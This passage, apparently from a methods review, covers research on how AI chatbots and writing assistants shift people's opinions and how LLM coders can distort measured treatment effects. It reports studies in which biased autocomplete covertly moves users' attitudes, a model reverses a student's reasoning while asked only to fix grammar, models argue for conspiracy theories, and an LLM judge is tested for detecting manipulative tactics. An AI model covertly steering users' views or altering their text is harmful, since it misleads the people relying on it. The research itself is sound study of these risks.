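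Williams-Ceci and colleagues also warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift. Warnings did weaken persuasion in the chatbot experiments described earlier, where the AI openly argued for a position. People may find it easier to resist an AI that argues with them than a suggested phrase that continues their own sentence. Dolan reports that most participants called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and denied that the assistant had influenced them.

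### Topics and partial adoption

If people who reject an assistant's suggestions can still change their attitudes, the words people accept measure only part of the assistant's influence. The topics people choose to write about may capture some of the rest.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 1,291 writing sessions from the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues. They used language models to help identify 20 topics, such as addiction, loneliness and contact with friends and family, and to label the topics in each suggestion and passage of writing. The odds that a topic appeared in a participant's post were 3.97 times as high if the participant had seen at least one suggestion about it, and 1.65 times as high when counting only text the participant had typed. Each extra suggestion on a topic was associated with about 4.4 more words about it, of which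 the participant typed about two.

These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it generated each suggestion by continuing what the participant had just written. Someone who began to write about addiction would tend to get suggestions about addiction, even though the idea was their own. Bhat and colleagues say that their analysis is not strictly causal. Comparing the randomly assigned groups gives stronger evidence. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their text to addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote unaided, and those with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections.

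Bhat and colleagues also interviewed 19 people who had just written with such an assistant, replaying each session to prompt their memory. Many described reading a suggestion and asking themselves only whether they agreed with it. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Every sentence in the resulting post could be sincere and the post could still give a misleading picture of the writer's overall opinion, because the assistant's suggestions had determined which true points it included.

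Two others disagreed with the favourable suggestions and wrote replies to them. Because stance and argument content can change independently, a coder who looked only at stance would correctly find that the assistant had failed to persuade these two, or had even backfired, but would miss that it had set the subject of their argument.

Similarity scores should detect this sort of partial adoption, but results depend on which score a researcher uses. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026), 47 people read a short story by O. Henry and completed two writing tasks about it, one with an AI suggestion and one without. The researchers compared every response with the AI's suggestion for that task, including responses by people who had never seen the suggestion. Those responses are an essential baseline because people who write about the same story will use many of the same words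 and ideas anyway.

| Similarity to the AI's suggestion | Without the suggestion | With the suggestion | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words (Jaccard) | 0.093 | 0.108 | 0.050 |
| Grammatical structure | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.029 |
| Meaning | 0.642 | 0.676 | 0.086 |
| Positive or negative tone | 0.040 | 0.092 | 0.004 |

The score for meaning was 0.676 for people who saw the AI's suggestion and 0.642 for people who did not. With 47 people, this difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Without the comparison group, a researcher might have taken the 0.676 as a sign of heavy borrowing. Tone changed most clearly, but a similar tone does not show that people copied the AI's text.

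Participants' own accounts also point to partial adoption. Of the 37 who said they had used the suggestion, 22 said it gave them direction, and ten mentioned wording or paraphrase. Three of the four scores rose in the task where the AI supplied a complete answer, but only the score for tone rose in the task where it supplied just an outline. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the format of the help may not fully explain the different results. The study is small and tested several related outcomes, and Welzel and Vincent present it as exploratory.

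### Texts that misstate the writer's opinion

In the experiments described so far, the assistant pushed for one side. Ordinary writing tools aren't instructed to do this, but they can still change the position a text takes. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini to use as they liked. Of those 55, 27 had the model write much of the essay, and 28 used it lightly or not at all.

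The heavy users' essays were 68.9% more likely to take a neutral position than the control group's. The heavy users also said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as the control group was.

Abdulhai and colleagues interpret the neutral essays as a failure to convey what people thought. The experiment can't establish this, because participants chose how much to use the model. People with no strong opinion about money and happiness may have been more willing to let the model write for them, in which case their neutral essays would be accurate. Comparing all 55 people who had access to the model with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem, though it would dilute any effect among the heavy users. GPT-4o judged the stance of each essay, so its errors could also contribute to the difference.

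A second part of the same study avoids the problem of self-selection. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They asked three language models to revise the essays using the same expert feedback the students had received. The models changed the essays' meaning more than the students did in their own revisions, and in a more uniform direction.

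In one example, a student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready for them. A Claude Haiku model, asked to correct only the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It reversed the student's reason but kept the conclusion. The student never saw this version, so the edit changed the text without changing the student's opinion.

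People may also approve such changes when they see them. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100. For each statement, they also listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. One of three AI models then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the participant's own paragraph. Participants could edit the AI's text until it reflected their opinion, and then chose which version they preferred.

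Writers edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. In about half of those cases, they said it reflected their opinion better. Readers who did not know who had written each paragraph rated the writers as 4.5 points out of 100 more extreme and 7.8 points more confident when they read the AI version. Most writers had said they would not want AI to make their political views seem more extreme. In a later experiment, a new group of writers who were warned that this tends to happen edited no more often than the first group.

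Readers' ratings can show that a writer's own paragraph and the AI's version give different impressions, but not which is closer to the writer's opinion. Some people may hold stronger views than they can put into words, in which case the AI's version could be more accurate. Others may have approved a fluent paragraph without noticing that it went further than they would. Approving a paragraph is better evidence that the writer agrees with it than pressing a key to accept a suggestion mid-sentence, but it doesn't distinguish between these two possibilities.

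The shift towards extremity seems to conflict with the neutral essays in the study of money and happiness, probably because the models got different prompts. Röttger and colleagues always gave the model the writer's position, which it could then state more strongly. In the other study, a participant could ask for an essay on an open question, and a model given no position may discuss both sides. Researchers who use text to measure persuasion therefore can't assume that an assistant without instructions to persuade is a neutral baseline.

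### Conspiracy beliefs and social media posts

When people write without help after talking with a chatbot, copying is less of a problem. The effect on their writing can then be smaller than the effect on their beliefs, whereas writing assistants tend to affect writing more than beliefs.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated the chance that it was true from 0 to 100. They then talked with an AI that argued either for the theory, which the researchers call "bunking", or against it. The researchers did not include a group without persuasion because earlier studies of this kind had found almost no change in such groups.

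The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points after bunking and fell by 12.1 points after debunking, but the difference in size could easily be due to chance. The standard version of GPT-4o gave similar results. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, bunking raised belief by only 4.6 points, while debunking worked about as well as before.

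The fourth experiment added a writing task. Its 1,272 participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before the conversation and another afterwards, and rated how likely they would be to share each. They talked with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 or GPT-5.2. Claude, Gemini and Grok each moved belief substantially in whichever direction they argued. Claude raised belief by 23.2 points when bunking and lowered it by 17.1 points when debunking. GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote the theory or argued against it, so belief fell by 14.0 points even in its bunking group.

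People's posts changed mainly after debunking. The proportion who wrote a post supporting the theory and were likely to share it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion likely to share a post against it rose by 22.2 points. After bunking, the proportion likely to share a supportive post rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and about 4 with Gemini, but fell by 20.8 with GPT-5.2. None of the increases was statistically significant. Even when Costello and colleagues counted only conversations in which the model had argued as instructed, debunking changed posts about three times as much as bunking did.

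A researcher who measured only belief would conclude that these AIs are about equally good at spreading and correcting conspiracy theories, while one who measured only posts would conclude that they are much better at correcting them. Yet people whose beliefs changed more also tended to change their posts more, with correlations of 0.41 in the bunking group and 0.34 in the debunking group. As in the invented toll experiment, the two measures were moderately correlated across individuals but still disagreed about how the conditions compared.

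Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they publish than about what they privately believe, since sharing a false story can damage their reputation. In support of this, debunking also had a larger effect than bunking on the posts of people whose beliefs had not moved in the AI's direction. But the percentages combine the stance of a post with the writer's willingness to share it. Someone who wrote a more supportive post after bunking but was unwilling to share it would not count towards the increase. The gap may therefore reflect willingness to share more than what people wrote.

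Five language models scored the stance of the posts, and the researchers used the median score. One researcher also coded 150 posts by hand, and the direction matched the median score for 87% of them. Scoring errors would matter most if they were more common after one type of conversation, but they are unlikely to explain a threefold difference.

Participants' ratings of the AI showed a different pattern from the other measures. In the first experiment, trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after bunking and by 0.37 after debunking. Participants also thought the bunking AI gave stronger arguments and more new information. This preference for bunking may not be stable, because debunking received higher ratings in a pooled analysis of the paper's four experiments that included only conversations where the model complied.

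### How writing can change the writer

Writing may itself change people's opinions, as well as recording, accurately or not, how they have been influenced. According to self-perception theory, people who lack a firm opinion work out what they think partly by observing what they do. Someone who has just written three sentences in favour of standardised testing may conclude that they favour it, even if the sentences came from an assistant.

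Psychologists have also found that arguing against one's own view can change it. One explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having said something one doesn't believe, which people can relieve by moving their opinion closer to what they said. Another is biased scanning, in which a person who looks for arguments on one side later recalls them more easily and so gives them more weight. Sterling Williams-Ceci, the lead researcher on the autocomplete experiments, told Dolan that any of these processes could explain the results and that the experiments were not designed to distinguish between them.

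The evidence slightly narrows the possible explanations. People who accepted no suggestions also changed their attitudes, so they cannot have inferred their opinion from accepted text, although their own sentences may have drifted towards the assistant's topics. Dissonance should matter most for people who argue against their own view, and those people accepted the fewest suggestions. The interviews by Bhat and colleagues suggest a more ordinary explanation. One participant accepted a general sentence about social media connecting people, felt that it needed support, and added a personal experience that was the most convincing part of the argument.

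If writing changes attitudes, a writing task is part of the treatment. An essay added to a chatbot experiment as a second measure may alter the attitude ratings, especially if participants write it before giving those ratings. Costello and colleagues asked for the new belief rating before the second post, so the post could not have affected that rating.

### Separating copying from belief

A later writing task without the assistant would help to distinguish copying from a change of mind. Suppose Ruth writes about the toll with a biased assistant, then writes about it again a week later without one. She can no longer accept the assistant's sentences for convenience, so any influence it still has on her text must come through her memory or her opinion. None of the writing-assistant experiments described above included such a task.

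| What happened during the first essay | Later essay's arguments | Later essay's stance | Later attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| She copied for convenience | No change | No change | No change |
| She already agreed and liked the wording | Little change | No change | No change |
| She remembered the arguments but not as reasons to agree | Closer to the AI's | No change | No change |
| She came to agree | Usually closer to the AI's | Closer to the AI's | Closer to the AI's |

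Here, change means a difference from a control group that wrote its first essay without help. The patterns would appear only in group averages. They would be less clear-cut than in the table because people may repeat their first essay to seem consistent.

To find out whether copying itself changes attitudes, researchers could show a third group the same kind of suggestions but disable the key that accepts them. If this group's attitudes changed as much as those of people who could accept suggestions, reading them would be enough to produce the change. Half of each group should also answer the attitude question without writing the second essay, to check whether that essay affects the answer.

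The main obstacle is the number of participants a study needs. A study needs around 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the survey effect that Jakesch and colleagues found. In the Levers experiments, only about 40% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. If a writing assistant's effect faded as much, to 0.08 standard deviations, a study would need about 2,450 people per group to have the same chance of detecting it.

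## Whether language models can replace human coders

If 2,450 people in each of two groups write an essay, someone has to label the stance and arguments of 4,900 essays. Jakesch et al. used human judges for this, while Abdulhai et al. and Costello et al. used language models. A model that labels text in place of a person is called an LLM coder. LLM coders are cheap, and they often agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. But they can still make the estimated treatment effect wrong, because the estimate depends on which texts they mislabel as well as how many.

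### How people and models code text

Human coding starts with a codebook, which defines each label and gives rules for doubtful cases. Coders reading Ruth's essay on the toll might mark the stance as "against" and the chatbot's argument about buses as "present". Two or more people label the same texts independently, usually after a practice round, and the researcher checks how often they agree.

Raw agreement is misleading when a label is rare. Suppose two coders each find a certain argument in 10% of essays. If they had handed out their labels at random, they would disagree on only 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of essays, so they would agree on 82% without reading a word. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of reliability, corrects for this:

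α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

If the coders actually disagree on 10% of essays, α is 1 − 0.10/0.18, or about 0.44. If the argument had appeared in half the essays, chance disagreement would be 50%, and the same 10% disagreement would give an α of 0.80. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

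To replace human coders with an LLM, a researcher puts the codebook and one text into a prompt, asks for a label, and repeats this for every text. Haman (2026) points out in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* that the "coder" is then one version of a model with one prompt and one set of settings. Changing any of these is like switching to a different human coder.

### The case for LLM coders

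The most obvious advantage of language models over human coders is cost. Haman tested how well 59 models sorted 1,000 short posts about academic research into categories such as praise, critique and sarcasm. The best low-cost models matched the reference labels 97% to 99% of the time, and several could label 50,000 posts for a few dollars. But AI models had written the posts, and Haman kept a reference label only if GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all agreed on it. Haman checked the labels afterwards, but the test leaves out posts that strong models disagree about, which are the ones a researcher would worry about.

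*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) uses real texts and makes a stronger case. The study took one yes-or-no coding task, such as deciding whether a text contains negative campaigning, from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts at random for each task. Three people and 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, then coded the texts using the same codebooks.

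In the seven tasks where people agreed most, the average agreement (α) between people was 0.61. Between models and people it ranged from 0.47 to 0.64, leaving out Mistral 7B, the oldest model. In the other seven tasks, α was 0.28 between people and 0.29 to 0.44 between the same models and people. The study's 165 crowd workers agreed with the three human coders less than the recent models did.

Models and people also had trouble with the same texts. In the more reliable tasks, the models matched one of the three people about 89% of the time when the other two agreed, and 66% of the time when the other two disagreed. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) reports a similar pattern in four other datasets, where disagreement among people predicted a model's agreement with an annotator better than the annotator's demographic group did.

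Nakamura and colleagues argue that much of this disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and vague codebooks, so researchers should not assume the human label is right when a person and a model disagree. When they rewrote one codebook with clearer rules, agreement between human coders (α) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved too.

However, the three human coders were the researchers themselves, and they deliberately had no training, practice round or discussion of difficult cases, so that they would have no information the models lacked. This also set a low standard for the models to meet, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. Their results therefore support replacing careful but untrained readers with LLMs, but don't show that LLMs match a trained team. An α of 0.28 is also poor agreement, whether the coders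 are people or models.

Language models can label text less consistently than human coders, which weakens consistency as an argument for using them. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, discuss a test by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling that repeated the same coding tasks over several months. The labels from proprietary models varied more between rounds than those from crowd workers. The labels from a Llama model run on the researchers' own computer varied less. A company can also change or withdraw a proprietary model, after which nobody can repeat the original coding.

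### Which judgements are harder

An early comparison that Haman reviews found ChatGPT better than crowd workers at labelling stance, relevance, topic and framing, at about a thirtieth of the cost. Other studies in the same review found weaker results on finer distinctions. For example, GPT-4 Turbo had high overall accuracy on debates about social policy, but its errors varied greatly between types of argument. Generative models did consistently worse than human coders in research on how texts frame an issue.

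A writer's overall stance is usually easier to code than individual arguments because the whole text offers several clues to it. Identifying an argument can depend on one sentence, and on whether the writer endorses the argument or mentions it only to reject it. A coder who noticed a topic an assistant had suggested but missed the writer's rebuttal would get both the stance and the assistant's influence wrong.

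People find some of these judgements hard as well. In Nakamura and colleagues' study, agreement between people (α) was 0.87 for negative campaigning but −0.02 for emotive rhetoric. Without such agreement, there is no stable standard for testing a model. But Haman also cites a study of ethnographic texts in which models were far too inaccurate for automatic use even on features that people coded consistently, so human difficulty doesn't explain every failure.

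Adding LLM coders helps less than adding human coders with independent judgement, because LLMs tend to make the same mistakes. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera compared five LLMs' labels for incivility in tweets by US legislators with human labels. For an average pair of models, both were wrong on 52% of the tweets that at least one got wrong. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 13%. All five models were wrong on 298 tweets, or 10.3% of the total. RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model that the researchers had trained on human labels, labelled 182 of those correctly.

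A median score from five LLMs, like the one Costello and colleagues used, therefore reduces the random errors of single models but leaves the errors they share. Nakamura and colleagues recommend that people review the texts on which models disagree. This can help reveal gaps in a codebook, but it would also miss shared errors, because the models agree on those texts.

### LLM hacking

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested how coding errors affect a study's conclusions. "LLM hacking" is the paper's term for when a researcher's choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a wrong conclusion, intentionally or not. The name comes from *p*-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

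The study repeated 37 coding tasks from published social science research, using 18 models and several prompts for each task, which produced 13 million labels. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether UK Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each test once with human labels and again with the labels from each model and prompt, and counted an LLM result as wrong if it led to a different conclusion than the human labels did.

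GPT-4o had the lowest overall error rate, 31%. Its labels showed a significant difference in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a significant difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time, for a combined 36%. The overall rate is the average of the 26% and the 36%. The smallest models had error rates of about 50%, barely better by this measure than random labels, which would have an error rate of about 53% because they almost always miss real differences.

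Baumann and colleagues compared conclusions about statistical significance, and a tiny change in the data can move a result across the significance threshold. Their 31% figure is therefore not the chance that any given finding based on an LLM coder is wrong. Error rates approached 70% for results close to the threshold but remained substantial further away, so borderline results account for only part of the problem.

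Researchers could easily manipulate results by choosing which model and prompt to use. For 94% of hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. In 68% of cases with a real difference, at least one combination reversed it. Reporting a single model and prompt therefore gives readers little protection against manipulation unless the researchers chose both before they saw any results.

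Baumann and colleagues found no significant correlation between a task's error rate and the level of agreement between human annotators. They conclude that high human agreement does not make a task safe to automate. Their evidence is limited because they had removed texts on which annotators disagreed. Agreement, measured by α, was therefore exactly 1 in most of the tasks for which they could calculate it, which left little variation to correlate with error rates. The removal also explains how their result can be consistent with that of Nakamura and colleagues, who kept the ambiguous texts and looked at agreement on labels instead of conclusions.

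With a random sample of only 100 human labels and no LLM labels, the false positive rate fell to around 10%, compared with 30% to 38% when researchers used LLM labels without correcting them. With 1,000 human labels, the overall error rate was about 20%, compared with 31% for GPT-4o. Since the study treats human labels as correct, the 20% must come from using a smaller sample, which can miss a difference that the full dataset reveals. Sample size does not explain GPT-4o's errors, because it labelled every text.

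The 18 models came from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3, Gemma and GPT-4o families, all of which are now old. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's tests included GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, and the smaller GPT-5.5-mini. In the legislators' tweets, Republicans were less uncivil than Democrats according to human labels, but more uncivil according to all ten combinations of LLM and prompt. Eight of those ten results were statistically significant.

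On the other two datasets, GPT-5.5 came close to the result from human labels in a study of political threats in articles, and the best models did so in a study of attack advertisements. Three datasets are too few to update the one-in-three figure, but they show that a much newer model can still reverse a finding. The researchers could tell which results to trust only because people had already labelled all the data.

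### Errors that differ between groups

A coder can make more mistakes on one experimental group's writing than on another's, even when participants are randomly assigned to groups. This is called differential coding error.

Suppose that 40% of texts in both groups truly support a claim, so the AI had no effect. The coder correctly flags 90% of these texts in each group. Among the other texts, it wrongly flags 5% in the control group but 20% in the AI-assisted group.

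| Share of all texts in the group | Control | AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Truly support the claim | 40% | 40% |
| Correctly flagged | 36% | 36% |
| Wrongly flagged | 3% | 12% |
| Measured support | 39% | 48% |

The coder's errors alone produce a measured effect of 9 percentage points. With 2,000 texts per group, the 95% margin of error would be about 3 points, so this false effect would be statistically significant. The same errors could also hide a real effect. If true support in the AI-assisted group had fallen to 27%, measured support would be 39%, the same as in the control group.

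Errors that are equally common in both groups do less harm. If the coder correctly identifies a share *s* of supporting texts and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the measured effect equals the true effect multiplied by *s* − *f*. If *s* is 90% and *f* is 5% in both groups, a true effect of 10 points would be measured as 8.5. These errors shrink the estimate, but they don't reverse its direction or create an effect where none exists.

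Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a coder's errors are random or concentrated in one group. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated a drug trial in which a coder labels medical notes for side effects. The true effect of the drug was 1.0. A coder with 85% accuracy and random errors gave an estimate of 0.62. Two coders with about 94% accuracy did worse. The one that mostly missed side effects in the treatment group gave 0.37, and the one that mostly missed them in the control group gave 1.43. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the same warning about a coder with 95% accuracy. With two groups of equal size, such a coder could create a false effect of up to 10 points if all its errors fell in one group and in the same direction.

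Yang and Wang also used eight LLMs to score essays from a real randomised trial of a reading programme for young children. The programme's estimated effect on writing about social studies was 0.44 with the original human scores, but between 0.19 and 0.35 with the LLM scores. The LLM estimate closest to the human one came from a model whose scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the human scores, so choosing the model with the highest correlation, 0.73, would have given a less accurate estimate. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) likewise found that standard accuracy scores did not reveal bias from the choice of model and prompt.

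Medical researchers have a related problem when the people assessing patients know who received the treatment. *Sensitivity Analysis for Binary Outcome Misclassification in Randomization Tests via Integer Programming* (2022) cites a large review of clinical trials that found bigger effects on subjective outcomes when this information was not properly concealed. In a study of writing assistants, researchers can leave each participant's group out of the prompt given to the language model coder, but they cannot remove traces of the AI from the text that could reveal the group.

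These traces could plausibly affect an LLM coder. Haman's review covers research on LLMs as judges, in which small changes in presentation altered the models' verdicts. AI-assisted texts may be more fluent, or mention topics the assistant tends to raise, whether or not the writer agrees with what it says about them. None of the coding comparisons described here measured error rates separately for AI-assisted and unaided writing, so the 20% in the example is an assumption. Human coders may have the same problem, since readers in Röttger and colleagues' experiment thought writers were more extreme and confident when shown the AI's version.

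### Correcting LLM labels with human labels

Researchers can correct for coding errors without knowing what caused them, provided that people label a random sample of the texts. *More power to you* (2023) applies this idea to randomised trials that use text as an outcome. For a comparison of two groups, the simplest version has five steps:

1. Use the LLM to code every text.
2. Draw a random sample of texts from each group.
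3. Have people code the sample without seeing the LLM's labels or the group names.
4. In each group, calculate the average human label minus the average LLM label for the sampled texts, and add this difference to the LLM's average for the whole group.
5. Subtract the corrected control average from the corrected treatment average.

In the example, the LLM's average is 1 point too low in the control group and 8 points too high in the AI-assisted group. Adding 1 point to 39% and subtracting 8 points from 48% gives 40% in both groups, which removes the false effect. A single correction for both groups would shift both averages by the same amount and leave the false effect at 9 points.

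Human coders need to choose their labels before seeing the LLM's, because they may otherwise defer to it. Haman cites an experiment in which an LLM's suggestions changed the labels people chose, which made the LLM look more accurate than it was.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because the difference in step 4 comes from a small sample. The margins below assume 2,000 texts in each group, with people coding 200 from each.

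| Method | Average estimate of the effect | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| People code all 4,000 texts | 0 | ±3.0 points |
| LLM codes all 4,000 texts, no correction | 9 points | ±3.1 points |
| People code 400 texts, no LLM | 0 | ±9.6 points |
| LLM codes all texts, corrected with 400 human labels | 0 | ±6.9 points |

Adding the LLM's labels narrows the margin of error from 9.6 points to 6.9. Reaching 6.9 with human labels alone would take about 770 of them. The LLM helps because the gap between its labels and the human labels varies less from text to text than the human labels do. If the LLM codes badly enough, the gap varies more than the human labels, and the corrected estimate is less precise than one based on the human labels alone.

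In Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's study of legislators' tweets, adding labels from a single LLM made the estimate less precise. When people had labelled 10% of the texts, the 95% interval was 0.25 wide using only those labels, 0.30 with the best LLM coder and 0.46 with the worst, which had mislabelled 48% of tweets. Combining three models brought the width back to about 0.25, roughly the same as with the human labels alone. Baumann and colleagues similarly found that corrections reduced false positives but could raise the rate of missed effects by as much as 60 percentage points compared with using uncorrected labels.

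Two established methods generalise the five steps. Design-based supervised learning (DSL) replaces each label with an adjusted value:

adjusted value = LLM label + (*S* / π) × (human label − LLM label)

Here *S* is 1 if a person coded the text and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the text would be chosen for human coding. Suppose π is 0.1 and the LLM wrongly labelled a text as supportive (1) when the human label is 0. The adjusted value is 1 + 10 × (0 − 1) = −9. This makes no sense as a label for a single text, but the text represents about nine others that nobody checked, and the adjusted values are correct on average. Researchers then use these values in an ordinary regression.

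Design-based supervised learning (DSL) remains valid however biased the LLM is, but the researcher must know each text's probability of being selected for human coding (π), and that probability can't be zero for any text. The researcher can give difficult texts a higher probability, as long as it is set in advance. If people code whichever texts look interesting or easy, π is unknown and the correction fails.

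Prediction-powered inference also corrects the LLM's average over all texts using its average error in a human-coded sample, and it can correct other estimates, such as regression coefficients, in a similar way. In its basic form, it assumes that the human-coded texts are a random sample from the same population as the rest. Human labels from an earlier experiment would not meet this condition if the new experiment used a different writing assistant, and the LLM could make different errors on the new texts. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) demonstrates free software for both methods.

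Both treat the human labels as the target, so neither removes a bias that the human coders share. When a codebook allows two readings of a text, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range. If 40% of texts clearly support the claim and 10% are ambiguous, support lies between 40% and 50%. If the treatment and control groups both have these percentages, the treatment effect could be anywhere from −10 to +10 points, which is a good reason to improve the codebook before running the study.

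The alternative annotator test assesses whether an LLM may replace an individual human annotator. Several people, usually at least three, label the same sample of texts. The researcher sets each person aside in turn and compares how well that person's labels and the LLM's labels match those of the others. The LLM passes if it does well enough in at least half of these comparisons, after an allowance for its lower cost.

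The test assumes that the human coders provide a sound standard and that the sample resembles the texts the LLM will code later. It also averages over the whole sample, so it can miss differences in accuracy between groups. The LLM in the example is right on 93% of control texts and 84% of AI-assisted texts, or 88.5% overall. If a typical human coder were right on 88%, the LLM could pass the test and still produce the false 9-point effect. Baumann and colleagues found that passing the test did not guarantee reliable conclusions.

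### DeepMind's judge of manipulative tactics

Deciding whether a chatbot's reply is manipulative is harder than coding a stance, because the coder must judge how the reply is meant to influence someone. At Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) used an LLM judge for this task in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. The judge checked for eight "manipulative cues", including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, false urgency, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception.

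To validate the judge, the researchers assembled 499 model turns (single chatbot replies) from 271 conversations, some from earlier studies with people and others synthetic. They collected 5,401 annotations from crowd workers, along with labels from experts and their own team. If the crowd annotations were spread evenly over eight cues and 499 turns, each pairing of cue and turn would have about 1.4, too few to show how much people agree on a typical pairing.

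The results depended heavily on how clear the cases were. For each cue, the team built a set of clear positive and negative examples, labelled by two to five outside experts. The judge labelled 94.8% of these correctly. It found 93.8% of the cues that were present, and 92.8% of its positive labels were correct.

For each cue, a second set contained up to 100 replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. It had many borderline cases and no obvious negatives. Compared with labels from two people, the judge was right only 57.3% of the time, and 69.9% of its positive labels were correct. This set can't show how often the judge misses a cue in ordinary conversation, because it included only replies that the earlier version had flagged.

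Experts also labelled a small number of these difficult replies. Their α was 0.15 with the LLM judge and −0.046 with lay annotators. Akbulut and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the judge has captured a more stable idea of manipulation than lay people have. The comparison suggests that lay annotators are a poor standard for this task. But 0.15 is close to chance, so it gives little reason to trust the judge on borderline replies.

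Such replies could also affect some conditions more than others. Akbulut and colleagues compared a model told to use manipulative tactics with one given only a hidden persuasive goal. If the explicit instruction produced blatant tactics and the hidden goal produced subtle ones, the judge would be more accurate in the first condition, and the measured difference between the conditions would partly reflect coding errors. The validation sets can't correct for this because they were not random samples of the experiment's replies. The researchers did, however, limit this analysis to conversations about public policy, the subject on which they had validated the judge.

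### When replacement is justified

In many experiments on AI influence, human coders can code all the text. Costello and colleagues' writing task produced about 2,500 posts, few enough for paid coders to handle, and using an LLM instead would save little compared with the cost of recruiting the participants. But nearly 77,000 people took part in the Levers experiments, so checking every factual claim in every conversation by hand would have been impractical.

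When there is too much text for people to code, an LLM can reasonably do most of the coding if people agree on the labels and also code a random sample from every condition. Researchers should fix the model and prompt in advance, and report the effect corrected for the LLM's errors, with its wider margin of error. Coding for overall stance will often meet these conditions. A check of a few dozen texts is too small, even when the results look reassuring. One member of Costello and colleagues' team coded 150 posts by hand. If split evenly between two groups, even that sample would measure the LLM's accuracy in each group only to within about 8 percentage points.

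Comparing many models or strategies requires more human labels, because the language model that codes the texts may make different errors in each condition. Having humans code 200 texts for each of the eight strategies in the Levers experiments would take 1,600 labels. At the error rates in the example, the difference between any two strategies would still have a margin of error of nearly 7 points, too wide to rank strategies whose true effects are 3 points apart.

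Using a language model with no human labels from the study itself is defensible for exploring a large collection of texts or choosing which ones people should read, but not as the only basis for estimating a treatment effect, particularly when one group wrote with AI help. For manipulative tactics, the evidence from DeepMind's judge supports using an LLM to find likely examples, while trained experts decide the borderline cases and read a random sample of the replies the LLM did not flag.

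## Ratings of agreement, trust and persuasiveness

Participants rate how much they agree with a message, how much they trust the chatbot or how persuasive it seemed, and researchers average the answers without needing anyone to code them. These ratings describe a message or its source, so they can change while the participant's own view of the issue stays the same.

### What each rating records

Agreement ratings measure how far a reader accepts a message's content. Attitude scales also measure agreement, but with a statement of opinion that stays the same before and after the conversation, such as "the city should introduce a road toll". If a chatbot tells Ruth that the city's buses are too slow, she may agree completely because she already thought so, and her support for the toll may not change. A message that only repeats its readers' opinions can therefore get the highest agreement rating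 in a study without persuading anyone.

Trust is confidence in the source. It can rise without any change in a person's view of the issue, for example because the chatbot was polite, admitted a weakness in its case or got an unrelated fact right. A rise in trust also doesn't show which way opinions moved. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, trust in AI rose both when the AI argued for a conspiracy theory and when it argued against one.

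Health researchers divide perceived persuasiveness into message perceptions, such as whether an advertisement is informative or grabs attention, and effects perceptions, such as whether it discourages the viewer from smoking. Questions about effects resemble the change questions discussed earlier, and people may also use them to express an opinion they already held. Message perceptions don't concern the rater's own views, so someone who firmly disagrees with an argument can still give it the highest rating.

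People who rate an argument's persuasiveness may also be thinking of its effect on others. Dillard and Ye (2008), in *The perceived effectiveness of persuasive messages*, found that most raters had more than one person or group in mind when they judged how effective a message was. For example, a participant could call an argument persuasive because she expects it to win over her neighbours.

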